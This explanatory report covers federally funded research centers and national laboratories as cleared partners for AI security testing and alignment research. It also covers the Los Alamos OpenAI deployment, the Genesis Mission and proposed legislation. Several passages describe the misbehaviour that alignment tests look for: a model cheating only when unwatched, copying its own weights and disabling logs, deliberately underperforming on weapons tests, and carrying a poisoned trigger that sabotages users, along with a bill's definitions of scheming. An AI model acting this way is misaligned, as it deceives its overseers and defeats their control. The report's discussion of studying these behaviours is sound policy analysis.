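# National laboratories and federally funded research centers as cleared partners for AI safety work

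## What these research centers are and why they can work on both sides of classification

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that a contractor runs for a US government agency under a long-term agreement. The best known are the Department of Energy's national laboratories, including Los Alamos, which the government founded during the Second World War to develop the atomic bomb. Other centers work on air traffic, radio astronomy, cancer or Army policy. Many FFRDC employees hold security clearances and see classified information, while colleagues at the same organization publish papers and work with universities and companies.

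That combination has drawn interest from people concerned about AI safety. Since 2025, AI companies have placed frontier models (the most capable of their time) in the national laboratories, and some of the government's own testing of such models is now classified. If more AI work becomes classified, the people who check these models will need clearances, and the national laboratories and other FFRDCs ("the centers") already employ thousands who have them. People disagree about how much of the checking the centers should do.

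### What a center gets and what it owes

The centers date from the Second World War, when the government had trouble recruiting scientists for radar and atomic bomb work under federal employment rules. Contractors are not bound by many of those rules, including limits on pay and hiring. Gallo (2026), in the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, gives this flexibility as the original reason for having contractors run the centers. The agency that funds a center and approves its work is called its sponsor. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for contracting, an agency may set up a center only for a special long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively.

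A center has more access than ordinary contractors to government data, employees, and buildings, and to the sensitive and proprietary data of the government's suppliers. For example, a center that advises the Air Force on an aircraft may see designs that the manufacturer would not show a rival. In return, the center must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and be free of organizational conflicts of interest, which arise when an organization's other business gives it a stake in its findings.

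A center must also not use its access to compete with private firms. The older text of the regulation, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, says mildly that this is "not the Government's intent." The rewritten text in *FAR Overhaul* says that centers "must not" do it, and the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* has bound that department's contracting officers to the rewrite since February 1, 2026. The change is mostly in tone, since Gallo, who cites the older text, already describes a prohibition. The rule is meant to give companies less to fear from showing a center their secrets, because the center may not bid against them.

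An AI company's most valuable secret is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds them can run and study the model directly. A research center looks like a good place to send them because the rule bars it from using such access to make a competing bid. But the regulation mainly gives centers access to what the government holds. It does not let a center demand weights from a company, so a laboratory that wants to study a commercial model's weights needs the company's agreement.

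The regulation encourages long relationships between centers and their sponsors because continuity helps a center attract good people, learn what its sponsor needs and respond quickly. An agreement runs for up to five years, and the sponsor may renew it, after a review, for up to five more at a time. Battelle, a nonprofit research company, has run the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory under the same contract since 1964. Pece's *Reclassification of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* explains why federal statistics now count the centers among the government's own research performers, although contractors run them.

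### Forty-one centers of three types

As of February 2026, 12 federal agencies sponsored or co-sponsored 41 centers. The Department of Energy had 16, the Department of Defense 10, the National Science Foundation five, and the Department of Homeland Security three. Other agencies had the remaining seven. The *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), the official register from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, names each center's operator and sponsor.

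The government sorts the centers by what they do. Twenty-six are research and development laboratories, such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which build and test new technology. Ten are study and analysis centers, which advise agencies on policy and strategy, as RAND's Project Air Force has done since 1946. The other five are systems engineering and integration centers, which help agencies specify, choose and test complicated systems. The largest of these by spending is the National Security Engineering Center, which MITRE runs for the Department of Defense.

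Together the centers spent over $31 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, or 17 percent of all federally funded research and development, up from 5 percent in 1953. The money is spread very unevenly. By Gallo's figures, the 16 Energy centers account for about $21.3 billion, including about $10.7 billion for the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia), a third of the total for all the centers. The work has also become more applied, with basic research falling from 38 percent of the centers' federally funded work in fiscal year 2007 to 21 percent in 2024.

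The table gives the size and type of several centers that work on national security or computer security, with figures again from Gallo.

| Center | Operator | Sponsor | Type | Federal R&D spending, FY2024 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia National Laboratories | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | Energy | R&D laboratory | 4,584.0 |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | Triad National Security | Energy | R&D laboratory | 3,918.3 |
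| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Energy | R&D laboratory | 2,188.8 |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | UT-Battelle | Energy | R&D laboratory | 2,091.2 |
| National Security Engineering Center | MITRE | Defense | Systems engineering | 1,431.7 |
| Software Engineering Institute | Carnegie Mellon University | Defense | R&D laboratory | 147.4 |
| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | RAND | Homeland Security | Study and analysis | 77.6 |
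| National Defense Research Institute | RAND | Defense | Study and analysis | 71.5 |
| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | MITRE | Commerce | Systems engineering | 23.6 |

### The operator and the center

A national laboratory's operator is usually an organization created to run it. Triad, which runs Los Alamos, is a partnership of Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System, and Sandia's operator is a subsidiary of Honeywell. Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories are FFRDCs, and the Department of Energy runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for the nuclear stockpile, oversees the three weapons laboratories.

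MITRE and RAND, by contrast, are nonprofit companies that each run several centers and also do other work. MITRE's *R&D Centers* lists six, with sponsors ranging from the Department of Defense to the Internal Revenue Service. The company also has an independent research program that covers artificial intelligence. RAND runs four centers and says they all produce only studies and analysis. RAND's centers accounted for about $235 million of federal research spending in fiscal year 2024, compared with about $2.4 billion for MITRE's.

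RAND's other work has other sources of funding. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports company revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal year 2025, including $59.2 million from contributions and $32.2 million from foundations. The company's Center on AI, Security, and Technology belongs to a division for global and emerging risks, and the government's register does not list the center as an FFRDC. A RAND paper on AI may therefore not be the work of a federally funded center, and readers have to look inside the paper to find out. This matters legally because the ban on competing with private firms applies only to the FFRDC. Its parent company and the parent's other subsidiaries may bid for federal contracts like any other company.

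University affiliated research centers are easy to confuse with FFRDCs because they also have a long-term sponsor and access to sensitive information. Unlike FFRDCs, they must belong to a university and have education as part of their mission, and they have more freedom to compete for public and private contracts. There are 15, including the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, and all are sponsored by parts of the Department of Defense.

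### Classified information and Restricted Data

Classified information is information the government has judged too damaging to national security to release. Officials mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret by how much damage they expect disclosure to cause, and a person needs both a clearance and a work-related reason to see it. Most of it is in a category called National Security Information. The president sets the rules for this category by executive order, and a later president can change them.

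The Atomic Energy Act creates a category, Restricted Data, for information on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* describes a classification system that operates outside the one set up by executive order. Lawyers often call such information "born secret" because it is restricted by its subject, without anyone having to decide to classify it. On this reading, a physicist who works out a weapon design at home may have created Restricted Data. The courts have never fully settled how far that reaches. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the appeals court ruled.

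According to the Department of Energy's *A Classification Overview of Restricted Data (RD) and Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* (2010), only the department can decide that something is Restricted Data, and only the department can declassify it. Ordinary classified documents can become public automatically after a set time, but documents containing Restricted Data cannot, even if someone has written a declassification date on the front. A document that may contain Restricted Data must go to the department's Office of Classification before any public release. An in-between category, Formerly Restricted Data, covers matters such as stockpile numbers and weapon yields. It is still classified despite its name, and the Energy and Defense departments decide on it jointly.

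Both systems could apply to AI. If a model gives a correct and detailed answer to a question about nuclear weapon design, the answer may be Restricted Data. A finding that a model can break into military networks falls outside the Atomic Energy Act and would come under the executive order.

### Two kinds of work at one site

A laboratory keeps classified and open work apart by separating the buildings, the computers and the people who may use them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's secure facilities are next to the Livermore Valley Open Campus, 110 acres that it shares with Sandia. The laboratory's *A Destination for Excellence* (2026) describes the campus as an "open, unclassified environment" for partners from industry and universities. Livermore Computing's *new account setup* lists an open facility with the supercomputer Tuolumne, a secure facility with El Capitan for classified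 work, and a further network for secret national security information. The open facility contains a "collaboration zone" and a smaller "restricted zone," so access differs even within unclassified work.

These centers can work on both sides of classification because much of the science underlying a classified program is not itself classified. A journal can publish a numerical method for simulating an explosion, but not the dimensions of the warhead it is applied to. A cleared scientist can read published research and use it in classified work the same day. Moving work out of the classified side is slower, since it may need review first.

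### Security testing and alignment research

At first sight, safety work on AI models divides in a way that fits this layout fairly well. Security testing measures whether a model can help someone do harm by nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber means, or whether the model itself can be attacked or stolen. Alignment research studies whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend, how to make it do so, and how to detect when it does not.

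In a security test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, a tester asks the model for help with successive steps of the design, compares each answer with what a working weapon requires, and estimates how much time or expertise the model would save a real builder. The comparison is the hard part because the correct answers are Restricted Data, so a tester without a clearance cannot tell whether the model is right.

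To test whether a model hides its aims from its testers, a researcher might set it the same task twice, each time with an easy way to cheat, but include signs that people are watching in only one version. If the model cheats only when the signs are absent, its good behavior under test is poor evidence of how it behaves in use. A researcher who has the weights can also look inside the model for whatever corresponds to this difference. This is alignment research, and it requires no knowledge of weapons, but it does require close access to the model, often for a long time. It also benefits greatly when other researchers can repeat the experiment and challenge the conclusion.

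Some cases involve both security testing and alignment research. The most important are tests for loss of control, which examine whether a model could act outside the direction of the people responsible for it. Suppose testers want to know if a model can copy its own weights to an outside server and switch off the logs that would reveal the copying. This takes hacking skills, which a cyber testing team can measure. Whether the model would ever do this without instructions is a question about its aims, and belongs to alignment research. A loss-of-control test that leaves out either question gives little information about the actual danger. Security testing also usually assumes a human attacker, and in these cases there may not be one.

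Deliberate underperformance causes a related difficulty. If a model can recognize a weapons test and give worse answers than it could, a reassuring result in this most conventional kind of security testing depends on an alignment question that the testers may never have asked. An adversary may also tamper with the training data so that a certain phrase makes the finished model sabotage its user's work. The attack produces a model with aims its developers did not intend. Anyone who wanted to bar a center from alignment research would have to decide what the center should do about such a model.

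For now, much of the secrecy concerns the tests. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the Director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model exceeds a classified threshold of cyber capability. Companies still sell many of their strongest models to the public, and researchers without clearances can study those. But the government could also classify model weights and training methods. University groups and nonprofit institutes would then lose access to the systems that most need study unless their members obtained clearances, and the centers would be among the few places left with both the permission and the scientists to study them. Weapons and cyber testing would go to the centers almost by default. Alignment research might move there too, stop, or continue elsewhere on weaker models. Some people want the centers to take it on, some would limit them to security testing,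 and others want to keep alignment research in open institutions.

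## What AI companies and the national laboratories have agreed since 2025

Most of the big American AI companies now have some arrangement with the national laboratories. Under the most substantial one, a classified supercomputer in New Mexico holds a copy of OpenAI's model weights, while others are little more than a signed statement of interest. How much an arrangement matters for AI safety depends on whether the laboratory does security testing or alignment research on the model. Using the model as a tool for science or weapons work is not safety work, even when the subject is sensitive.

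### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI's work with Los Alamos began with a safety project. The company's timeline, in *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*, starts in July 2024 with an agreement to explore the safe use of multimodal AI (models that handle images or sound as well as text) in the biosciences. OpenAI has since said that the work included assessing whether its most advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon. In October 2024 Los Alamos published a report on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, which tends to make them better at scientific problems.

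OpenAI's agreement with the national laboratories, announced on January 30, 2025, was mainly about using its models. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (OpenAI, 2025) said the company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a similar model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with Nvidia chips, for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that Venado would move to a classified network, which OpenAI's post did not mention. OpenAI announced the agreement in Washington, ten days after President Trump's inauguration, at a meeting with members of Congress and representatives of the new administration. *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (Axios) described the announcement as part of an effort to work with the new government.

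OpenAI and Los Alamos listed nearly identical purposes for the models: basic science, treating disease, energy, fundamental physics, protecting the power grid and computer networks, and detecting biological and cyber threats. None of these, including the security purposes, involves studying the models themselves. OpenAI also said it would support the laboratories' nuclear security work, with "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from company researchers who hold clearances. The announcement contains no other safety provisions. OpenAI did not say who would review the uses or whether reviewers could reject them.

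On August 28, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, which was by then on the classified network. The National Nuclear Security Administration's parallel release, *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), refers only to "o-series" models. The laboratory's examples of the planned work were "studying plutonium aging" and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats." NNSA's acting administrator said the agency was already using its computers to apply AI to diagnostic data, experimental designs and the running of its facilities.

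A number of open research projects lost access to Venado when it moved to the classified network. In its first year, researchers had used it to study materials, disease and the power grid. Los Alamos planned to bring in two more supercomputers in the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. One machine can't serve open and classified users at the same time, so a laboratory that wants to study the same model in both settings needs two computers and two copies of the model.

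Joshua Keating, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026, gave the fullest public account of the installation of OpenAI's o3 on a supercomputer there in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. He disclosed that Vox's parent company has a partnership with OpenAI. Keating wrote that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the model's weights. The supercomputer has no connection to the wider internet. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and scientists hope to use AI and the test data to predict how aging weapons would perform, without exploding any. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested that AI could also help find a less reactive high explosive, or make components cheaper and safer to manufacture.

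Los Alamos has a copy of the OpenAI model's weights on its own machine, but its scientists may be unable to study them. By Keating's account, staff use the model as a chatbot from their desktop computers, typing a question and reading the answer. A researcher with working access to the weights could also record the numbers inside the model while it answers, suppress some of them to see what changes, or train the model further and check whether it picks up a bad habit. Much of the research on hidden aims in AI models depends on such experiments. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos mentioned in its announcements any permission to examine or alter the model, and a company has obvious reasons to refuse it. But the difficult step of getting the weights into a cleared building is done, so the same copy could in principle be used for alignment research if OpenAI agreed.

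### The AI Jam and the chatbots

On February 28, 2025, four weeks after the Los Alamos announcement, about 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day trying out OpenAI's reasoning models, including o3-mini. The organizers had planned for 1,000 participants and called the event the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session." The laboratories were Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Idaho, Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Princeton Plasma Physics. Participants brought more than 4,000 research questions, on subjects from natural pesticides to nuclear forensics, and typed more than 20,000 prompts.

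Asking thousands of specialists to try a model on problems they know well is a decent way to find out what it can do. A record of o3-mini's errors in nuclear forensics, for example, would have been useful to people who test models for dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's summary of the day gave the number of questions and prompts but no assessment of the answers. Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, attended at Oak Ridge, and both talked about speeding up science and staying ahead of other countries.

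Some laboratory employees had been using commercial models for longer. In May 2024, Sandia introduced an internal chatbot for sensitive but unclassified questions. According to *Sandia National Laboratories Develops Generative AI Platform*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, Sandia does not share the questions and answers with Microsoft or OpenAI, and the system does not learn from them. This privacy makes such a system acceptable to a weapons laboratory, but it also prevents the company from learning how weapons scientists use its model, so the laboratory itself has to notice if the model behaves oddly.

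Anthropic also took part in the February event. In July 2025 it announced that Lawrence Livermore would extend Claude for Enterprise, the version it sells to organizations, from a pilot to the whole laboratory, about 10,000 people. Staff would use it for everyday unclassified work such as analyzing data and generating hypotheses. The service reached far more laboratory staff than the Jam had, but it was a subscription, so Anthropic kept the model's weights. The federal ban on Anthropic in 2026 made the future of such arrangements uncertain.

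### The Genesis Mission

In 2025 the government began to turn these separate arrangements into a program. That year's budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, gave the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to work with industry on what the law calls "transformational artificial intelligence models." Jacob Wentz explains the reasoning in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. AI companies are running short of good training data, and the laboratories have decades of archived measurements. The laboratories also have supercomputers that can simulate nuclear reactions or the decay of materials, which produces data not found on the web. Models trained on that data could then help design further experiments.

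President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department program applies AI to science and aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the central project, an "American Science and Security Platform" that will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. Seven of the 26 challenges that the department set for the mission concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American.

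On December 18, 2025, the Department of Energy announced that 24 organizations had signed memorandums of understanding. The signers listed in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) include the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, the chipmakers AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel and Nvidia, and cloud and data companies such as Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave, Oracle and Palantir, but not Meta. Such memorandums usually record an intention to cooperate without obliging anyone to deliver anything. That appears to be true here, since the department said that some signers had projects under way with the laboratories and others had only "expressed interest" in response to a request for information. The department was also still collecting responses to a separate request on AI for national security.

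The Department of Energy gave the companies a more definite role when it launched the Genesis Mission Consortium on February 9, 2026. The University of Washington's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026) describes it as a coordinating body that matches partners, publicizes funding and handles agreements. By July the consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that members had by then pledged over $800 million in computing, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding. The department did not say what the companies would get in return.

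In October, industry pledges jumped to $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from eleven partners (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed, so Anthropic was still a partner in the mission in the year of the federal ban. Chipmakers account for more than 60 percent of the total, so most of what the laboratories stand to gain is computing power. By late November, industry's combined commitment was $2.5 billion, which implies that the October figure already included most of July's pledges. The value of pledged credits also depends on the prices the companies charge.

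The research awards are separate from the consortium. The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals for them and had chosen 297 projects by October, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Large teams had to include a company to apply, and in the first 278 awards companies outnumbered the universities, laboratories and nonprofits. Teams usually keep the rights to their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them, according to *Energy GENESIS*, a report in the trade publication MeriTalk of a talk by Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, who directs the mission.

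After a year, the mission had about 70 consortium members and commitments of more than $5 billion from some 15 federal agencies, but Gil said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that it was "limited by funding." Both chambers of Congress had turned down a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered at most about $468 million for Genesis work. Industry has pledged more than five times the Senate figure, although the pledges may cover several years. A program funded this way will tend to focus on what its partners sell, which is AI for research.

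One small product of the mission deals with safety. In October 2026 the department released a free package of instructions for AI coding tools, and staff at Pacific Northwest and Berkeley led the work. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026), the package includes guidance on AI safety and on evaluating and monitoring agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A scientist can ask a coding assistant to check a program for safety problems, and the assistant will follow the laboratories' guidance. The package offers advice for careful users but no new findings about how models behave. Anyone can download it and suggest changes, which makes it much more open than anything on Venado.

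Wentz's main concern about these partnerships is data theft. Weapons systems are on closed networks, but much of the supporting research is not, and each company or cloud service that joins gives intruders another way in. A foreign intelligence service could steal valuable data from a partner without breaking into a laboratory. He recommends strict identity checks for the shared platform and keeping the most sensitive data within the laboratories.

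### The model the weapons laboratories are training

The laboratories also build models. In December 2025, Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore announced a working prototype of a shared language model called Chandler, funded by NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing program. Project leader Siva Rajamanickam said in Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) that commercial models often answer the weapons laboratories' questions poorly because the relevant data has never been available for training.

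That data is also hard to move, even from one weapons laboratory to another. The project gets around this with federated learning, which leaves the data in place and moves the model instead. Each laboratory starts with the same model and trains its copy for a while on its own data. A server then averages the three copies, weight by weight. If a weight is now 0.2 at Sandia, 0.5 at Los Alamos and 0.8 at Livermore, the new value is 0.5, if each copy counts equally. The server sends the averaged model back and the next round begins. The team also tried a variant without a central server, in which a randomly chosen laboratory does the averaging each round. This takes more memory at the laboratories, so the team uses the server for its larger models.

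Max Carlson of Sandia described the state of the work in August 2026 in slides titled *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*. The team started with Meta's Llama models, in sizes from one billion to 70 billion weights, and later added one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Anyone can download these models. To test the method, the team first used about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public scientific preprints, split three ways as if each laboratory owned a third, so that it could compare the federated model with one trained on the whole collection at a single site. Training the eight-billion-weight model took 45 hours at one site and 28 hours across three, including some time spent waiting for machines. The federated run of the largest model was still unfinished. Carlson gave no scores that would show whether the federated model was as good as the one trained at a single site.

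The team also has a second collection, made up of the laboratories' own data, and its initial set includes about 150 million tokens from Sandia. Neither Carlson nor the Sandia article says that any of it is classified. The goal is to train on classified data, and Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing for the NNSA program, said that the agency will need to do this and to retrain the models regularly. So far, the public evidence shows only that the method works on open papers and unspecified laboratory data.

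The project still has to show that the model will not memorize its training data, and the laboratories are working on this. Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training word for word, so a model trained on Livermore's files could reveal a warhead's dimensions to a user at Sandia who had no work-related reason to see them. A trilab model trained on weapons data would be useful because of the kind of knowledge that security testers hope not to find in commercial models.

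For alignment research, the important difference from Venado is that the laboratories can examine Chandler's internals, alter it and publish what they find in its unclassified versions without asking a company for permission. But university researchers can do the same with Llama, so a cleared laboratory adds little in that respect. It could contribute by studying how training on classified material changes a model's behavior, for example whether the model becomes more willing to help with dangerous requests on other subjects. Carlson had different plans for the project, and the team is reusing the method to train models of physical equations for Genesis.

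### How much of this is safety work

| Arrangement and date | Who gets what | Classified part | Stated purpose | Safety testing or research announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Venado: agreed January 30, 2025; running by August 28, 2025 | Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia use o3; a copy of the weights is on site | Yes, since Venado changed networks in 2025 | Science and weapons work | Review of nuclear security uses; advice from cleared OpenAI staff |
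| AI Jam: February 28, 2025 | About 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories try OpenAI models for a day | None announced | Science | None |
| Claude at Livermore: July 2025 | About 10,000 staff can use the chatbot | No | Science and general laboratory work | None |
| Genesis memorandums: December 18, 2025 | 24 organizations agree to cooperate; no specific deliveries announced | None announced | Science, energy and national security | None |
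| Genesis Consortium: from February 9, 2026 | Mission receives computing, model access and some money | None announced | Science, energy and national security | None in the pledges; the mission itself released safety guidance for coding tools |
| Trilab model: prototype announced December 2025 | Three laboratories share weights and keep their data | Intended; not confirmed | Weapons laboratory work | Work to prevent memorization |

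The main purpose of every agreement in the table is to use AI for something other than safety work. OpenAI's promised review and advice on Venado concern careful use, and nobody has announced a study of o3's aims or its behavior under testing. The clearest case in this history of testing a model for dangers is the OpenAI and Los Alamos biology project, which predates the Venado agreement. Los Alamos's reference to "guardrails against biological threats" could equally mean more such testing or biodefense in general.

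The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists adversarial testing of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, along with assessments of models' scientific abilities. NNSA also worked with Anthropic on a classifier for dangerous nuclear questions. Most of this work has happened outside the big agreements, so counting agreements understates the amount of security testing. The count is probably a better guide to the amount of alignment research, which is also missing from the department's list.

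Press releases are an incomplete record of the agreements and the work done under them. They are not contracts, their writers would rather publicize work on cancer drugs than failed tests, and they may omit classified projects entirely. Unannounced work at the laboratories is more likely to be security testing than alignment research, because security testing more often has to be secret, although a company could insist on secrecy for any research that involved its model weights.

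Keating's interviews give a little evidence of what the staff think about. Geoff Fairchild, the deputy director of the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told him that he had no estimate of the chance that AI leads to a global catastrophe, and doubted that most of his colleagues did. "I don't think I've ever had that conversation," he said. A few people interviewed on an official tour may not be representative of some 18,000 employees, but Fairchild works in the office where one would most expect the subject to come up.

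## The view that the centers should take on alignment research

The case for giving alignment research to the centers is strongest if outsiders lose access to the most capable models. Companies still sell many of those models, so part of the argument is about preparing for a change that may never happen.

### Why the work might need a cleared institution

University researchers without access to classified models could still study weaker ones, but some of the behavior they worry about may appear only in stronger models. For example, a method for catching models that behave well only when observed may look reliable because researchers have tried it only on models that cannot detect when they are being observed. Testing it on a model that can would require access to a classified one, which takes a clearance, an approved computer and a good deal of time.

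The developer's own cleared staff could do this, but their employer benefits if the model looks safe. Government testers have less of a stake in the answer, but they may not have the model for long. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that under Executive Order 14409, the government can ask participating developers for a covered frontier model (one above the classified cyber threshold) for up to 30 days before selected partners receive it. That is long enough to run a prepared set of hacking tests but short for working out why a model cheats, and researchers who do work it out may have to start again with the next version.

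An FFRDC could keep a team on alignment research for years under its renewable agreement, and pay more than the civil service. Its staff could also test outside researchers' methods on models those researchers aren't allowed to see. If a university group published a way to detect deception in Llama, the center could try it on a classified model. With the sponsor's permission, it could then publish whether the method still worked, without releasing the model's weights or outputs. Researchers elsewhere would know whether to rely on the method.

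Security testers need some of the same expertise as alignment researchers to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming. A laboratory without it would have to accept a weak result as the model's true ability or ask the model's developer to explain it.

### The proposed National AI Laboratory

The most detailed plan for a dedicated center is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which followed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Federation wants the Department of Commerce to sponsor a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory. Commerce now sponsors only one FFRDC, the small cybersecurity center that MITRE runs.

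The laboratory would develop tests that predict how well AI models do real work, and would help turn those methods into international standards. It would advise on which models and chips need export controls. It would also look for security problems, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards, tampered training data, leaks of sensitive information and help with biological weapons. The Federation also includes research on interpretability, robustness and control under security. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from the numbers inside it. Robustness is a model's ability to keep working properly when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Control researchers look for ways to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to.

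Interpretability and control overlap heavily with alignment research, although the Federation does not use that term. It justifies the work as a way to make American AI secure enough for people to adopt and other countries to buy. It also expects much of the security work to need no classified information, though some staff would need clearances for particular jobs, such as checking whether a model could leak a specific secret. The National AI Laboratory would therefore be mostly open, with some cleared staff, and the Federation's case for it would hold even if no model were ever classified.

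The Federation's main argument is about hiring. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the maximum salary for nearly all government employees. An FFRDC could pay more than the government and give researchers the freedom, which many companies do not, to work on basic questions and publish the answers. The Federation points out that many leading industry researchers have looked for university jobs despite much lower salaries. That is some evidence that freedom to publish would attract people, though professors also choose what they study. The Federation does not explain who would decide what the laboratory's researchers could publish.

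The plan offers a pilot and a full laboratory. The pilot, called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The full laboratory would be closer in size to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, which the Federation puts at about 700 people and $130 million a year. Neither would train frontier models, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Researchers would experiment on models that others had trained, and on small ones of their own, with a computing budget of millions of dollars a year. This is a sensible way to save money on alignment research, but it works only if companies share their weights, and the plan includes no power to make them.

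Commerce would have to show that no existing source meets the need, publish at least three notices over 90 days, get the plan through a White House procurement review and choose an operator. MITRE's cybersecurity center took 17 months to go from its first notice, in April 2013, to a signed contract. From that case and an earlier one at the Department of Homeland Security, the Federation estimates that the process would take 12 to 18 months. Hiring cleared staff and setting up secure computers would take more time after that. If the government waited to start until models were classified, it could go two years or more without anyone in place to study them.

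A sponsor could ask existing centers to take on alignment research. The Federation of American Scientists argues that they cannot do the job, because the Software Engineering Institute works on defense, MITRE's center on cybersecurity, and Los Alamos and Berkeley mostly on using AI for science. That is a fair description of their current work, but a sponsor could change it. In its 2026 paper on the executive order, the Federation recommends MITRE, the Software Engineering Institute and two other defense centers as outside assessors of the government's cyber tests, partly because they already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The recommendation concerns security testing, but the same advantages would help a center start alignment research quickly.

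The Federation also published a plan for expanding the government's own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at Commerce. CAISI was formerly the US AI Safety Institute and has been called CAISSI since 2026. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of this "CAISI+" at $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It would have its own highly secure computers for holding and studying frontier models, and would borrow computers and secure rooms from the Energy and Defense departments for top secret work. Because CAISI already exists, the expansion could begin sooner than a new FFRDC, but its staff would be federal employees and would need special exemptions from the hiring rules.

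### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill on September 29, 2025, that would address the laboratories' lack of access to commercial models. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of the bill's passage. Developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. A laboratory could then study a commercial model without relying on the company's goodwill, provided the Secretary made the request.

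The program would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident," and two kinds of incident are matters for alignment research. One is "scheming behavior," which means deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding abilities and objectives or by trying to undermine oversight or shutdown. The other is a "loss-of-control scenario." A model meets that definition if it does any of the following:

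- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- departs from its operators' rules
- changes its safety constraints without permission
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- undermines oversight or shutdown
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

The item on goals is close to a definition of misalignment, but the list also covers ordinary failures. A chatbot that answers in English after a user asks for French has behaved contrary to its instructions, so nearly every model would count as likely to cause an incident unless the department applied the definition more narrowly. The list also includes threats to infrastructure and damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the bill's announcement from Senator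 Josh Hawley's office, describes a program for tracking concerns about national security, civil liberties and labor protections. The department could spend most of its effort on those concerns and still comply.

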